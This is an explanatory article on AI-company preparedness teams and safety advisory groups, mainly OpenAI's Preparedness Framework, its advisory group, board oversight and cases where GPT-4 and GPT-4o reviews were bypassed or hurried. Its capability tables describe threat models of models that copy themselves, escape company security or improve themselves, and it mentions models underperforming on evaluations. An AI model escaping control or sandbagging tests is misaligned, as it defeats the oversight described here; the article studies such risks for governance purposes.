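# Preparedness teams and internal safety advisory groups at AI companies

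## What preparedness teams, product safety staff and advisory groups each do

A preparedness team at an AI company forecasts, tests for and plans against catastrophic risks from the company's most capable models (the trained systems that run inside products such as ChatGPT). Product safety staff write the rules for using the company's products, reduce everyday harms, and act when someone misuses a released product. Some companies also have a standing internal advisory group, with members from several departments, that reviews the safety evidence on a new model and recommends to leadership what to do with it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a Preparedness team in 2023 and a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that December. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each divide the work differently.

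### Why companies test before release

Large AI models pick up abilities in training that nobody planned, and developers may not notice a dangerous one until someone looks for it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, lists this among the main difficulties of governing such models, along with the difficulty of preventing harm once a model is in use and the speed at which models can spread. A company that finds a dangerous ability before release can still hold the model back, and it has more time to build protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its safety framework (a company's published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results), notes that protections such as tighter security take a while to build. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's model Astra can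 already, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The basic tool is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do in an area where ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These definitions date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. If those leave doubt, it can add slower work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts attack the model to see what they can get out of it. The testers try to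 match a determined attacker by using the model's highest settings and the best supporting software they have, and by running a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the same model.

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has used two, High and Critical, since 2025. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when they open a route with no real precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development. Automated tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, so people have to weigh all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

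Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, limiting who gets access, and securing it against theft. The risk that remains once they are in place is called residual risk. Safeguards often leave the model's abilities intact. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen still can after it has learned to refuse, so residual risk depends on how often someone gets past the refusal and how soon monitoring detects it. In 2023 OpenAI planned to measure residual risk by running the same capability tests on the model before and after adding safeguards. By 2025 it had dropped that approach as flawed and instead assessed each safeguard separately. One likely reason is that a model that refuses the test questions scores low even if an attacker could still get the answers from it.

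### Preparedness and product safety side by side

OpenAI first divided its safety teams by how far off the dangers were. As The Decoder described it in 2023, Safety Systems dealt with current models, Preparedness evaluated new and more powerful "frontier" models, and Superalignment tried to anticipate threats from superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* gives protecting users' privacy and keeping models from giving false information as examples of Safety Systems' everyday work. OpenAI gave Superalignment four years to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent systems and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023. The head of Preparedness told a US Senate forum that OpenAI wanted to think about risks from the near term to the longer term, and that his team was driving the work on catastrophic risks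 (Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*).

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi liked the split, reasoning that what works on an earlier problem will probably fail on a later one. That seems right, though limited. For example, teaching a chatbot not to invent facts does little to help test whether its successor could design a weapon.

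OpenAI drew the map differently in February 2025, in a paper for the Paris AI summit. In OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, the preparedness team identifies, forecasts and measures frontier capabilities and the catastrophic risks they might bring. Research teams work on making models safe, reliable and faithful to what people intend. "Platform safety" teams write the usage policies, watch how people use the models and how the models behave, take enforcement action, and pass what they learn back to the other teams. These platform safety teams are product safety staff under another name, and the contrast with preparedness looks like this:

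| | Preparedness team | Product safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, AI that speeds up its own development | Emotional distress, privacy breaches, false information, scams and other misuse |
| Severity | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Mostly below that level |
| Timing | Mostly before release, beginning with forecasts | Mostly after release, with some work at launch |
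| Evidence | Capability evaluations, expert attacks on the model, threat models | Real conversations, rates of harm among users, user feedback, clinicians' advice |
| Power | Reports and recommends | Writes usage rules and enforces them against users |

Product safety and preparedness staff use different evidence because they deal with different harms. Product safety staff can count harms, and OpenAI has advertised for a product manager to track how common they are, along with safety outcomes on its platforms. Nobody can measure the rate of AI-assisted pandemics that way, so preparedness staff work from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about. OpenAI's mid-2026 job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* is for someone to write these accounts for every area of misuse and for loss of control over AI, forecast the risks, and help estimate how much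 risk remains after safeguards.

Product safety staff who find a user running a scam can ban the account themselves, but a preparedness researcher who finds that a model could help kill thousands of people writes a report, and senior people decide whether to hold the model back. They keep that decision for themselves because holding back a model may cost the company a great deal, while banning one account costs almost nothing. Oddly, this means that the staff who study the worst harms depend most on somebody else to act.

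### One model, two questions

Before OpenAI releases a new model, it might ask how the model will respond to a user in emotional distress and whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

The distress question belongs to product safety. OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being outside the Preparedness Framework, as it has done with persuasion since 2025. In the five-step process OpenAI has described for such problems, staff map the kinds of harm, measure them with tests and real conversations, check their definitions with outside mental health experts, then retrain the model and change the product. Much of this happens after release. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, when GPT-5 was already in use, with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut responses that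 fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.) Other fixes do not change the model. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) covers parental controls, introduced in September 2025, and a planned feature for adults to name a trusted contact.

The preparedness team tests whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen before the model is released, because the first failure could be a catastrophe and fixing the problem afterwards would be too late. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. The tests cover five stages of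 making a weapon, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They include practical tasks such as fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong and ordering materials over the internet.

The 2023 framework uses an example test to show what added help means. Undergraduates with some biology coursework try to write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model's contribution is how much better the students do with it. If they do no better, it has added little, even if experts find its answers impressive. A large enough contribution would put the model at High, and OpenAI would then need adequate safeguards before releasing it.

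The division between preparedness and product safety is less clear once safeguards have to work in a product. At OpenAI, a Model Policy team decides what the model says to a student who asks about viruses. The team's areas include both catastrophic risk and mental health, according to OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*. The staff who write and enforce the usage rules work with Preparedness and help decide which laboratories get fuller access, according to OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*. Preparedness staff also work on products already in use. In OpenAI's job advertisement *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, the new hire monitors safeguards over time and studies customer complaints. The same advertisement places Preparedness inside Safety Systems, though the two were separate in 2023.

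Preparedness work has also extended to user distress. When OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, named user mental health alongside cybersecurity among the harms in question (Fortune, 2025). Such harms are hard to sort by severity because even a rare one could reach thousands of people. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. OpenAI's framework also requires a harm to be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, which would probably exclude a slow harm that staff can measure and reduce. That condition is defensible, but it leaves out some harms that are very large in total.

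Who is responsible for the pathogen question today is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both a report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026 and the company's denial.

### Why put a group between the testers and the chief executive?

A release raises more questions than any one team can answer, which is one reason for testers to take their results to an advisory group and not only to the chief executive. The biologists who ran the pathogen tests, for example, may know little about whether a monitoring system will catch misuse, or what the law requires. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes a safety review that draws on research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. An advisory group gives such people a standing forum where they can disagree.

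The evidence also needs to be tested by a group with some distance from both the evaluation and the product. Evaluators may trust a test too much after spending months on it, and product staff want to launch what they have built. A more detached group can ask whether the test measured the right thing and whether the model performed below its ability. In 2023, OpenAI gave its SAG the task of judging the strength of evidence about catastrophic risk.

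A written recommendation also leaves a record that a private conversation would not. If it is overruled, the board can later see what the chief executive knew at the time. OpenAI promised in 2023 to document its reports and decisions and to share them with the board and, with some redactions, its employees. A dated record can make a bad decision harder to take, even if the advice is not binding.

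These benefits depend on who sits in the group. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate appoints the members and the chair, so the person who receives the advice also picks the advisers. A group can also blur responsibility, because the testers can say they reported the problem and the chief executive can say the experts were satisfied.

### Advising, approving, vetoing and overseeing

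People often describe these bodies as if they could all stop a release. Most cannot, and the verbs matter.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations about releases, but the company's leadership may reject them or decide without them. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for mental health. It says an outside council on well-being "will advise" while the company "remains accountable" for its choices.

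When a release requires someone's approval, the model cannot ship until that person agrees. At OpenAI, leadership has the power to approve releases. A veto is the power to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead, so the model ships if the person who holds the veto says nothing.

The role of OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is oversight, which means watching how others decide, demanding reports from them and, in some arrangements, stepping in. Under the company's rules, the board may reverse a decision by leadership. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) called this a veto over Altman, but its headline wrongly attributed the power to the safety team. "Veto" slightly overstates even the board's power, because a reversal comes after leadership has decided, and if the model is already out, withdrawing it does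 not undo what people have done with it. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that the SSC can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, which is much closer to a veto, provided the committee learns of the concerns in time.

A single body can advise on some matters and decide others. The SAG only advises on whether to release a model, but under the 2025 rules it approves the threat models behind the tests and makes the final decision on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework.

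### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies had to decide who should check whom long before AI companies did, and many adopted what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. According to Schuett, the first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who help the first line manage those risks but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of senior management, takes no direct part in the core business, and tells the board whether the company's risk management works. Outside auditors and regulators are more independent still. Most listed companies use the model, and it is especially common in finance, though it has critics.

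OpenAI's arrangements roughly fit the three lines of defense model. The research and product teams own the risk, and Preparedness and the SAG check them. But Preparedness staff also help build the safeguards whose strength they measure, so they check some of their own work. Neither body amounts to internal audit, the third line, since both answer to the leadership whose decisions an auditor would examine. Schuett argues that AI developers need internal audit as well.

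## OpenAI's first design: the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, 2023

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists four dangers for the team to track: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt without help. The team also had to write the company's policy on catastrophic risk, which OpenAI called a Preparedness Framework in a paper for the summit. OpenAI didn't use Anthropic's term, Responsible Scaling Policy, because better algorithms can make a model far more capable without scaling it up much.

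In the December 2023 talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) described Preparedness as the team that worries about what bad actors could do with AI as it improves. That description is a little too narrow, because the team's list of dangers also included a model copying itself onto other computers, which may not require a bad actor.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. He returned within five days under a new three-man board (Thorbecke, *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*). OpenAI published the framework, 27 pages marked "beta", on 18 December. Most of it was probably not a response to the crisis, despite the timing. OpenAI had already promised a governance structure in October. Madry said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* that his team had worked out the details over the past couple of months, and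 that the rules formalised many things the company already did. The crisis may still have shaped what OpenAI wrote about the board.

### The Scorecard and the monthly report

The team's main job was to keep a Scorecard, a running record of how dangerous OpenAI's models were in each of four categories. Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The team rated the risk in each category twice, before and after "mitigation", OpenAI's word in 2023 for safeguards. For the first rating, staff tested the most dangerous version of the model they knew how to make, including versions they had trained for a particular misuse and left without protections. The first rating determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft, and the second determined whether it could release the model.

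| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | With tools, finds and demonstrates valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | Finds and builds working attacks on unknown flaws in any software, or invents and carries out new attacks on well-defended systems given only a goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or gives anyone with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or does the whole engineering job once connected to equipment |
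| Persuasion | Writes material as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Does open-ended, novel machine learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself at a profit with little instruction, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research with no human help |

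OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to refine them. Critics mostly thought they were too high. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called the release a good day for AI safety, but added a day later that a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching critical in any category. thezvi argued that no small team can get as much out of a model as the whole internet will after release, so the thresholds need a margin for what the testers miss. Under these rules, even good advisers have little to act on if a dangerous model scores medium.

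OpenAI planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute (its computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. The nonprofit SaferAI preferred this to Anthropic's policy of testing at every fourfold increase. SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which a new ability emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so a model might change a lot between widely spaced tests.

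The team also had to forecast risks by studying how dangerous abilities grow as models get larger and watching for misuse of models already in use. Staff would send an early warning if they expected a rating to rise.

The search for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had yet listed, was a separate duty. OpenAI opened part of this search to the public through a competition that offered each of the ten best entries $25,000 in credits for using its models. Hundreds of people entered. The winning entries included a way to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and a way to interfere with patients' doses of medicine. According to OpenAI, the competition revealed new types of risk, though roughly 70 percent of entrants stressed persuasion, which the team was already tracking.

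Each month the team had to send the SAG, leadership and the board a report on its findings and any protective measures it wanted. This let a fairly junior part of the company regularly inform its directors, though the SAG's chair, leadership or the board could change how often the report came.

### What the ratings were supposed to stop

OpenAI attached three rules, which it called safety baselines, to the Scorecard. It would deploy a model only if the risk after mitigation was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. If a model's risk reached high before mitigation, OpenAI would tighten its security to keep anyone from stealing the model and using it without the protections. A forecast that a model would reach the relevant risk level was enough to trigger any of these rules.

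A model could therefore score high on the first set of tests and still be released if protections lowered its score to medium. Releasing it only to trusted customers might count as such a protection. If the score stayed at high, OpenAI could not deploy the model but could keep training it.

Akash (2024), in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, interpreted the rules as also allowing OpenAI to use such a model internally. Akash saw a particular danger in autonomy, because a model that can do open-ended machine learning work might do the most harm inside an AI company, where it could speed up the development of its successors.

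The development rule drew the sharpest reaction because it let OpenAI count a model's protections even when its risk without them was critical. thezvi responded "No no no no no!", arguing that a model that can break into any computer is dangerous while it is still in training, and that nobody knows the training process itself is safe. OpenAI partly addressed this concern: before relying on protections at that level, it wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. For persuasion, thezvi did not see how anyone could get such evidence.

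OpenAI also did not specify how much protection would be enough. Akash described a range of readings that fit the text. On the loosest, OpenAI could keep training a dangerous model until doctoral students could no longer trick it into designing a biological weapon. On the strictest, it could stop training until researchers understood much better how such models work. Choosing between them required judgement, and OpenAI created the SAG to advise on that choice.

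### The advisory group's founding rules

Leadership appointed the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board. Membership rotated every year, though leadership could reappoint people to keep some experience in the group. OpenAI expected the chair to rotate too. According to Madry's December talk, members would come from product and research as well as the safety teams. The chair made any final decision the group needed, so the other members were more like advisers than voters.

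The group assessed each case it received. The chair then sent the case to leadership with reasons and proposed next steps, and copied the board and the Preparedness team. These steps might include a new rating on the Scorecard, faster work on security, or a change to the framework. Leadership made the final decision.

OpenAI told the group to recommend measures that were "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and to treat a pause as a last resort that might still be necessary. This is a reasonable request to make of employees, but it means the advisers weigh disruption before leadership does. Leadership may then receive a compromise without seeing what a group concerned only with safety would have proposed.

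If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to handle its report urgently, and the chair would work with leadership on an immediate response. The SAG also had to call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff could practise their response and test it under commercial pressure. Akash liked the drills but wanted them monthly, or at least five times a year at first.

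OpenAI then added in brackets that its leadership could make decisions without the SAG, which did not have the ability to "filibuster". In the US Senate, a filibuster blocks a vote when a senator refuses to stop talking. An advisory group could similarly block a decision by never finishing its review, and the company had an obvious interest in preventing that. The clause also lets a chief executive withdraw a dangerous model immediately, without waiting for a meeting.

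But it was much broader than either purpose needed. Leadership could skip the SAG for any decision at any time, including a decision to release a model. OpenAI could have let leadership skip the group only to stop a model, or only after giving the group a fixed number of days.

### Two cases from the framework

OpenAI ended the document with two invented cases. In one, the company has just trained a model that turns out to be very persuasive.

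1. The Preparedness team's monthly report raises the model's persuasion rating to high, before mitigation, and includes the test results.
2. The SAG's chair accepts the evidence. OpenAI now cannot release the model until protections bring the risk down to medium, and it must secure the model against likely thieves, probably including foreign disinformation groups.
3. The team asks other departments which protections would work and draws up a plan. The SAG agrees with it, and the chair takes it to leadership. Leadership and the board both receive all the documents.
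4. Leadership accepts the rating and the plan. The board does not overrule it.
5. The SAG works with the Preparedness and security teams to put the protections in place. The Preparedness team keeps testing, and finds that the risk is still high without the protections but medium with them.
6. An outside auditor confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI releases the model.

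The fifth step is harder than it looks because a protection can lower a model's rating by more than it lowers the risk. In the framework's sample Scorecard, protections lower a model's persuasion rating from medium to low, and the sample tests measure political persuasion in particular. As thezvi pointed out, if the protection is a refusal to discuss politics, the model can still talk people into many other things.

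In the second case, nobody has built the dangerous model yet. The Preparedness team discovers a prompting technique that gets much more out of OpenAI's existing models. Staff update their forecasts and now expect cybersecurity risk to reach critical within six months, when a new model finishes training, so they ask for the fast track. The SAG and the chief executive agree with the forecast. OpenAI therefore cannot continue training the model until it has protections that will keep the risk at high or below, and it must also secure the model against everyone who would now want to steal it. The SAG consults the relevant teams and proposes a plan, the chief executive approves it, and the board again lets the decision stand. The team keeps testing every month, and an outside audit must confirm the results before development takes the model to critical.

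Stopping here would be a harder decision than in the persuasion case, because the chief executive would be interrupting an expensive training run based on an extrapolation, without a finished model as evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for writing down such a case, since a company that waits for proof of critical ability will already have a critical model on its computers when the proof arrives.

In both cases, though, everybody agrees at every step. The framework has no example in which the SAG rates a model high and the chief executive thinks it is medium. Under the rules the chief executive would prevail, because leadership decided on changes to the Scorecard. This makes baselines such as "Only medium or below can be deployed" much weaker limits on the chief executive, who decided what counted as medium unless the board overruled the decision.

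### Advice without a veto

The argument for OpenAI's design is that everybody knows who made the decision, so the chief executive cannot blame a committee if a release goes badly, and that one person can act within minutes in an emergency. The framework lists "a final decision-maker" as one of the structure's three aims, alongside a team doing the technical work and an advisory group with varied expertise. SaferAI considered the structure for safety decisions one of the framework's improvements on Anthropic's policy at the time.

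One critic, thezvi, objected that the design treated a decision to proceed and a decision to halt in the same way. He wanted the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board all to sign off on a risky release, and each of them to have a "big red button" for emergencies. He compared the design to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986, when engineers could advise against the launch but could not stop it. Akash proposed a smaller change, giving the SAG's chair and the head of Preparedness a veto each. OpenAI was already familiar with the idea, since it shared with Microsoft a Deployment Safety Board that approved releases of the most capable models.

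As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the four bodies with a veto would miss three in ten dangerous models and wrongly stop one in ten safe ones, independently of the others. Together they would let through fewer than one in a hundred dangerous models, but would also stop about a third of the safe ones. That may be worthwhile if a bad release could kill thousands of people. In reality, the four would not be independent, because they would all be reading the same report from the same team. Extra vetoes would therefore catch fewer dangerous models than in this example, and block fewer safe ones.

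A reader who replied to Akash raised a better objection, that letting the chair block a release gives leadership a reason to appoint somebody less cautious or less independent. The company may be better off with an adviser who spots problems and has to persuade people than with one who can block a release but doesn't notice the problems.

The reader's objection is persuasive mainly because leadership makes the appointments. The two usual complaints about the SAG are that it lacks a veto and that the person it advises picks its members. These are hard to fix separately, because a veto means little if the chief executive chose the person who holds it and can replace them after a year. The objection would be much weaker if the board alone appointed the chair for a fixed term.

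SaferAI and thezvi also wanted the group to include members from outside the company. An audience member at Madry's talk argued for this on the grounds that people who end up working at OpenAI are not a random sample of opinion about whether its AI is safe. Madry replied that the group existed to guide the company's internal governance, that it would also hear from outsiders, and that he disliked groupthink himself. But hearing from outsiders is weaker than making them members, since the insiders choose whom to hear and when.

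### What the board's power to reverse added

The board could review leadership's decisions, reverse them and order a different course. This probably changed little legally. The board had just fired its chief executive in November, and during that crisis Fortune (2023) quoted a law and business specialist who said the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally" without consulting investors.

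The framework gave directors an explicit way to overrule the chief executive without firing him, as thezvi noted. A board whose only real power is dismissal will seldom use it over a single model, and dismissal had proved risky in November, when nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees were ready to leave with Altman, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*.

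The flow of documents may have mattered more. The old board had accused Altman of not keeping it fully informed. Under the framework, directors were to receive the monthly report and the papers on each case without having to ask. If leadership skipped the SAG, the directors would still see the decision but would have no independent assessment to compare it with. The decision stood if the directors said nothing, and they might see it late because OpenAI set no waiting period between leadership's decision and a release.

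There was also reason to doubt that this board would object. Its three members were Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora. Gizmodo considered them much friendlier to Altman than the researchers and safety advocates who had left. Governance advisers told Fortune (2023) that the board needed people who really understood AI and that it lacked cybersecurity knowledge. In the framework's second case, the board would have had to judge a forecast about cyberattacks with help mostly from the people whose decision it was reviewing. It was also still dealing with the November clash. According to OpenAI, a committee of the board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review those events on 8 December, ten days before the framework came out.

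OpenAI has since dealt with part of this. It set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and Altman left it that September, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). It is harder to find out whether the directors use their power. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

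## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: reviews bypassed, hurried or outside the remit, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI's current directors disclose little about how they handle safety reviews, but two former directors testified about the subject in spring 2026, when a California jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Former executives also testified about how the company had treated its own safety checks. Some of the testimony concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft before it had a Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

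### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4

According to Microsoft's 2023 account of its safety policies, the two companies set up the safety board's procedures in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before anyone built it into another product. The reviewers' job included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models they had reviewed.

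This body was formally stronger than the SAG, because releases needed its approval. Its methods may have been rough. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in a deposition that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey collected this story from insiders for a book about OpenAI, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the excerpt that tells it.

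Toner described a pattern, though this incident alone could have been an honest mistake about which of three features had passed. On a podcast in May 2024, she said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", Silicon UK reported. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that in some cases he was "outright lying to the board". At the trial, she testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Tasha McCauley, who left the board at about the same time, testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

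In November 2022, Microsoft let members of the public in India try an early version of its Bing chatbot. Users were already complaining about it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Similar problems arose in February 2023, when the chatbot reached a wider public. It behaved so strangely in long conversations that Microsoft limited them to five turns. That month, Semafor criticised the company for not disclosing the India test at first.

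Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 before OpenAI had released the model and before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model had posed a huge risk, but she thought the test set a bad precedent. Windows Central reported that Altman did not tell the directors about the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. TechCrunch counts the test among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman a year later.

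The safety board's power to approve releases made no difference in India, because Microsoft went ahead without waiting for the board's decision. This has some relevance to proposals to give the SAG a veto, since a veto only works on models that reach the person who holds it. Microsoft was also one of the two companies that ran the board, which makes its decision to go ahead awkward.

### What Murati said under oath

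The best evidence about the safety board concerns another model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

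So the review took place, but only because one executive checked. Murati now runs a competing company, so her account calls for some caution. But she was describing her own conversation, and she named a colleague who could contradict her. She also criticised the directors for firing Altman, so she was hardly their ally.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending to the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Murati was probably talking about the same model. If so, her testimony supports Molo's claim about the false statement but contradicts his claim that there was no review. One of Musk's expert witnesses, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, said that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was charging $1,500 an hour and had to assume that Molo's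 facts were true, but he had a point, because a chief executive who gets away with skipping the review of a safe model can do the same with a dangerous one.

OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Its lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She may well be right, but that has no bearing on what happened in India. The jury never had to decide whom to believe about the safety board, because it found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

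OpenAI's later rules deal with much of this. Under the 2023 framework, the directors received the documents on each case, so they could check what the chief executive told them. An executive who is told today that the lawyers have exempted a model can ask the SAG, which has made the final decision in doubtful cases since April 2025. Leadership may still go ahead without the SAG's advice.

A repeat of the India test would be harder to prevent, because OpenAI's framework binds OpenAI but not its partners. A company that gives a partner an unreleased model needs a contract that forbids early deployment or a technical way to block it.

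### One week to test GPT-4o

By spring 2024 OpenAI had a Preparedness team, a safety framework and the SAG, and GPT-4o was its first major opportunity to use them. The company's leaders had set a May launch date. In July the Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that testers had compressed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints.

The Post based its account on three people who knew about the testing and spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the model.

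A member of the Preparedness team gave the Post the other side, also anonymously. He said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", and he described a good deal of preparation:

- In April he warned the company's leaders, including Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed on a fallback plan: if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
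- A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- The team warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

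These accounts are more compatible than the quotations suggest. The employees who complained were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new rules as an afterthought, but they had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of the Post's sources claimed that the company had skipped a test or that the model was dangerous. OpenAI does not seem to have broken those rules, since the 2023 framework set no minimum time for testing a model or for the SAG's review.

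A week of testing might be enough for a model that everybody expects to pass. But testers can sometimes get a higher score with another week, so short tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, which favors launching it. The SAG was supposed to catch such errors, but it was also short of time.

The fallback plan was a good idea. Testers are under pressure near a launch because a bad result could force the company to cancel its event, and a tested substitute makes a bad result much less disruptive. But the plan covered only alarming results, and hurried tests are more likely to produce unclear ones. For example, on the fifth day the model might do slightly better than expected at fixing failed laboratory procedures, and the biologists might want to repeat the test with other questions. That result would not be alarming, and with two days left, the easiest choice would be to record it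 as a pass.

Comments from two former OpenAI employees seem to support the critics, though only indirectly. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, resigned days after GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing the company's culture and processes in general. William Saunders, a former research engineer, spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had resigned in February, three months before the launch.

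Outsiders could not settle the matter. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that the public has "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own policies faithfully. The public learned about the hurried week only because employees talked to a newspaper.

The Preparedness team member said that the team was rethinking its whole approach and had told itself "Let's not do it again". Held said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. That is a promise about scheduling rather than a rule, and outsiders can't easily check it. The 2025 framework probably helps a little, because its reliance on automated tests makes a short timetable easier to meet, but the advisers still need time to think about the results.

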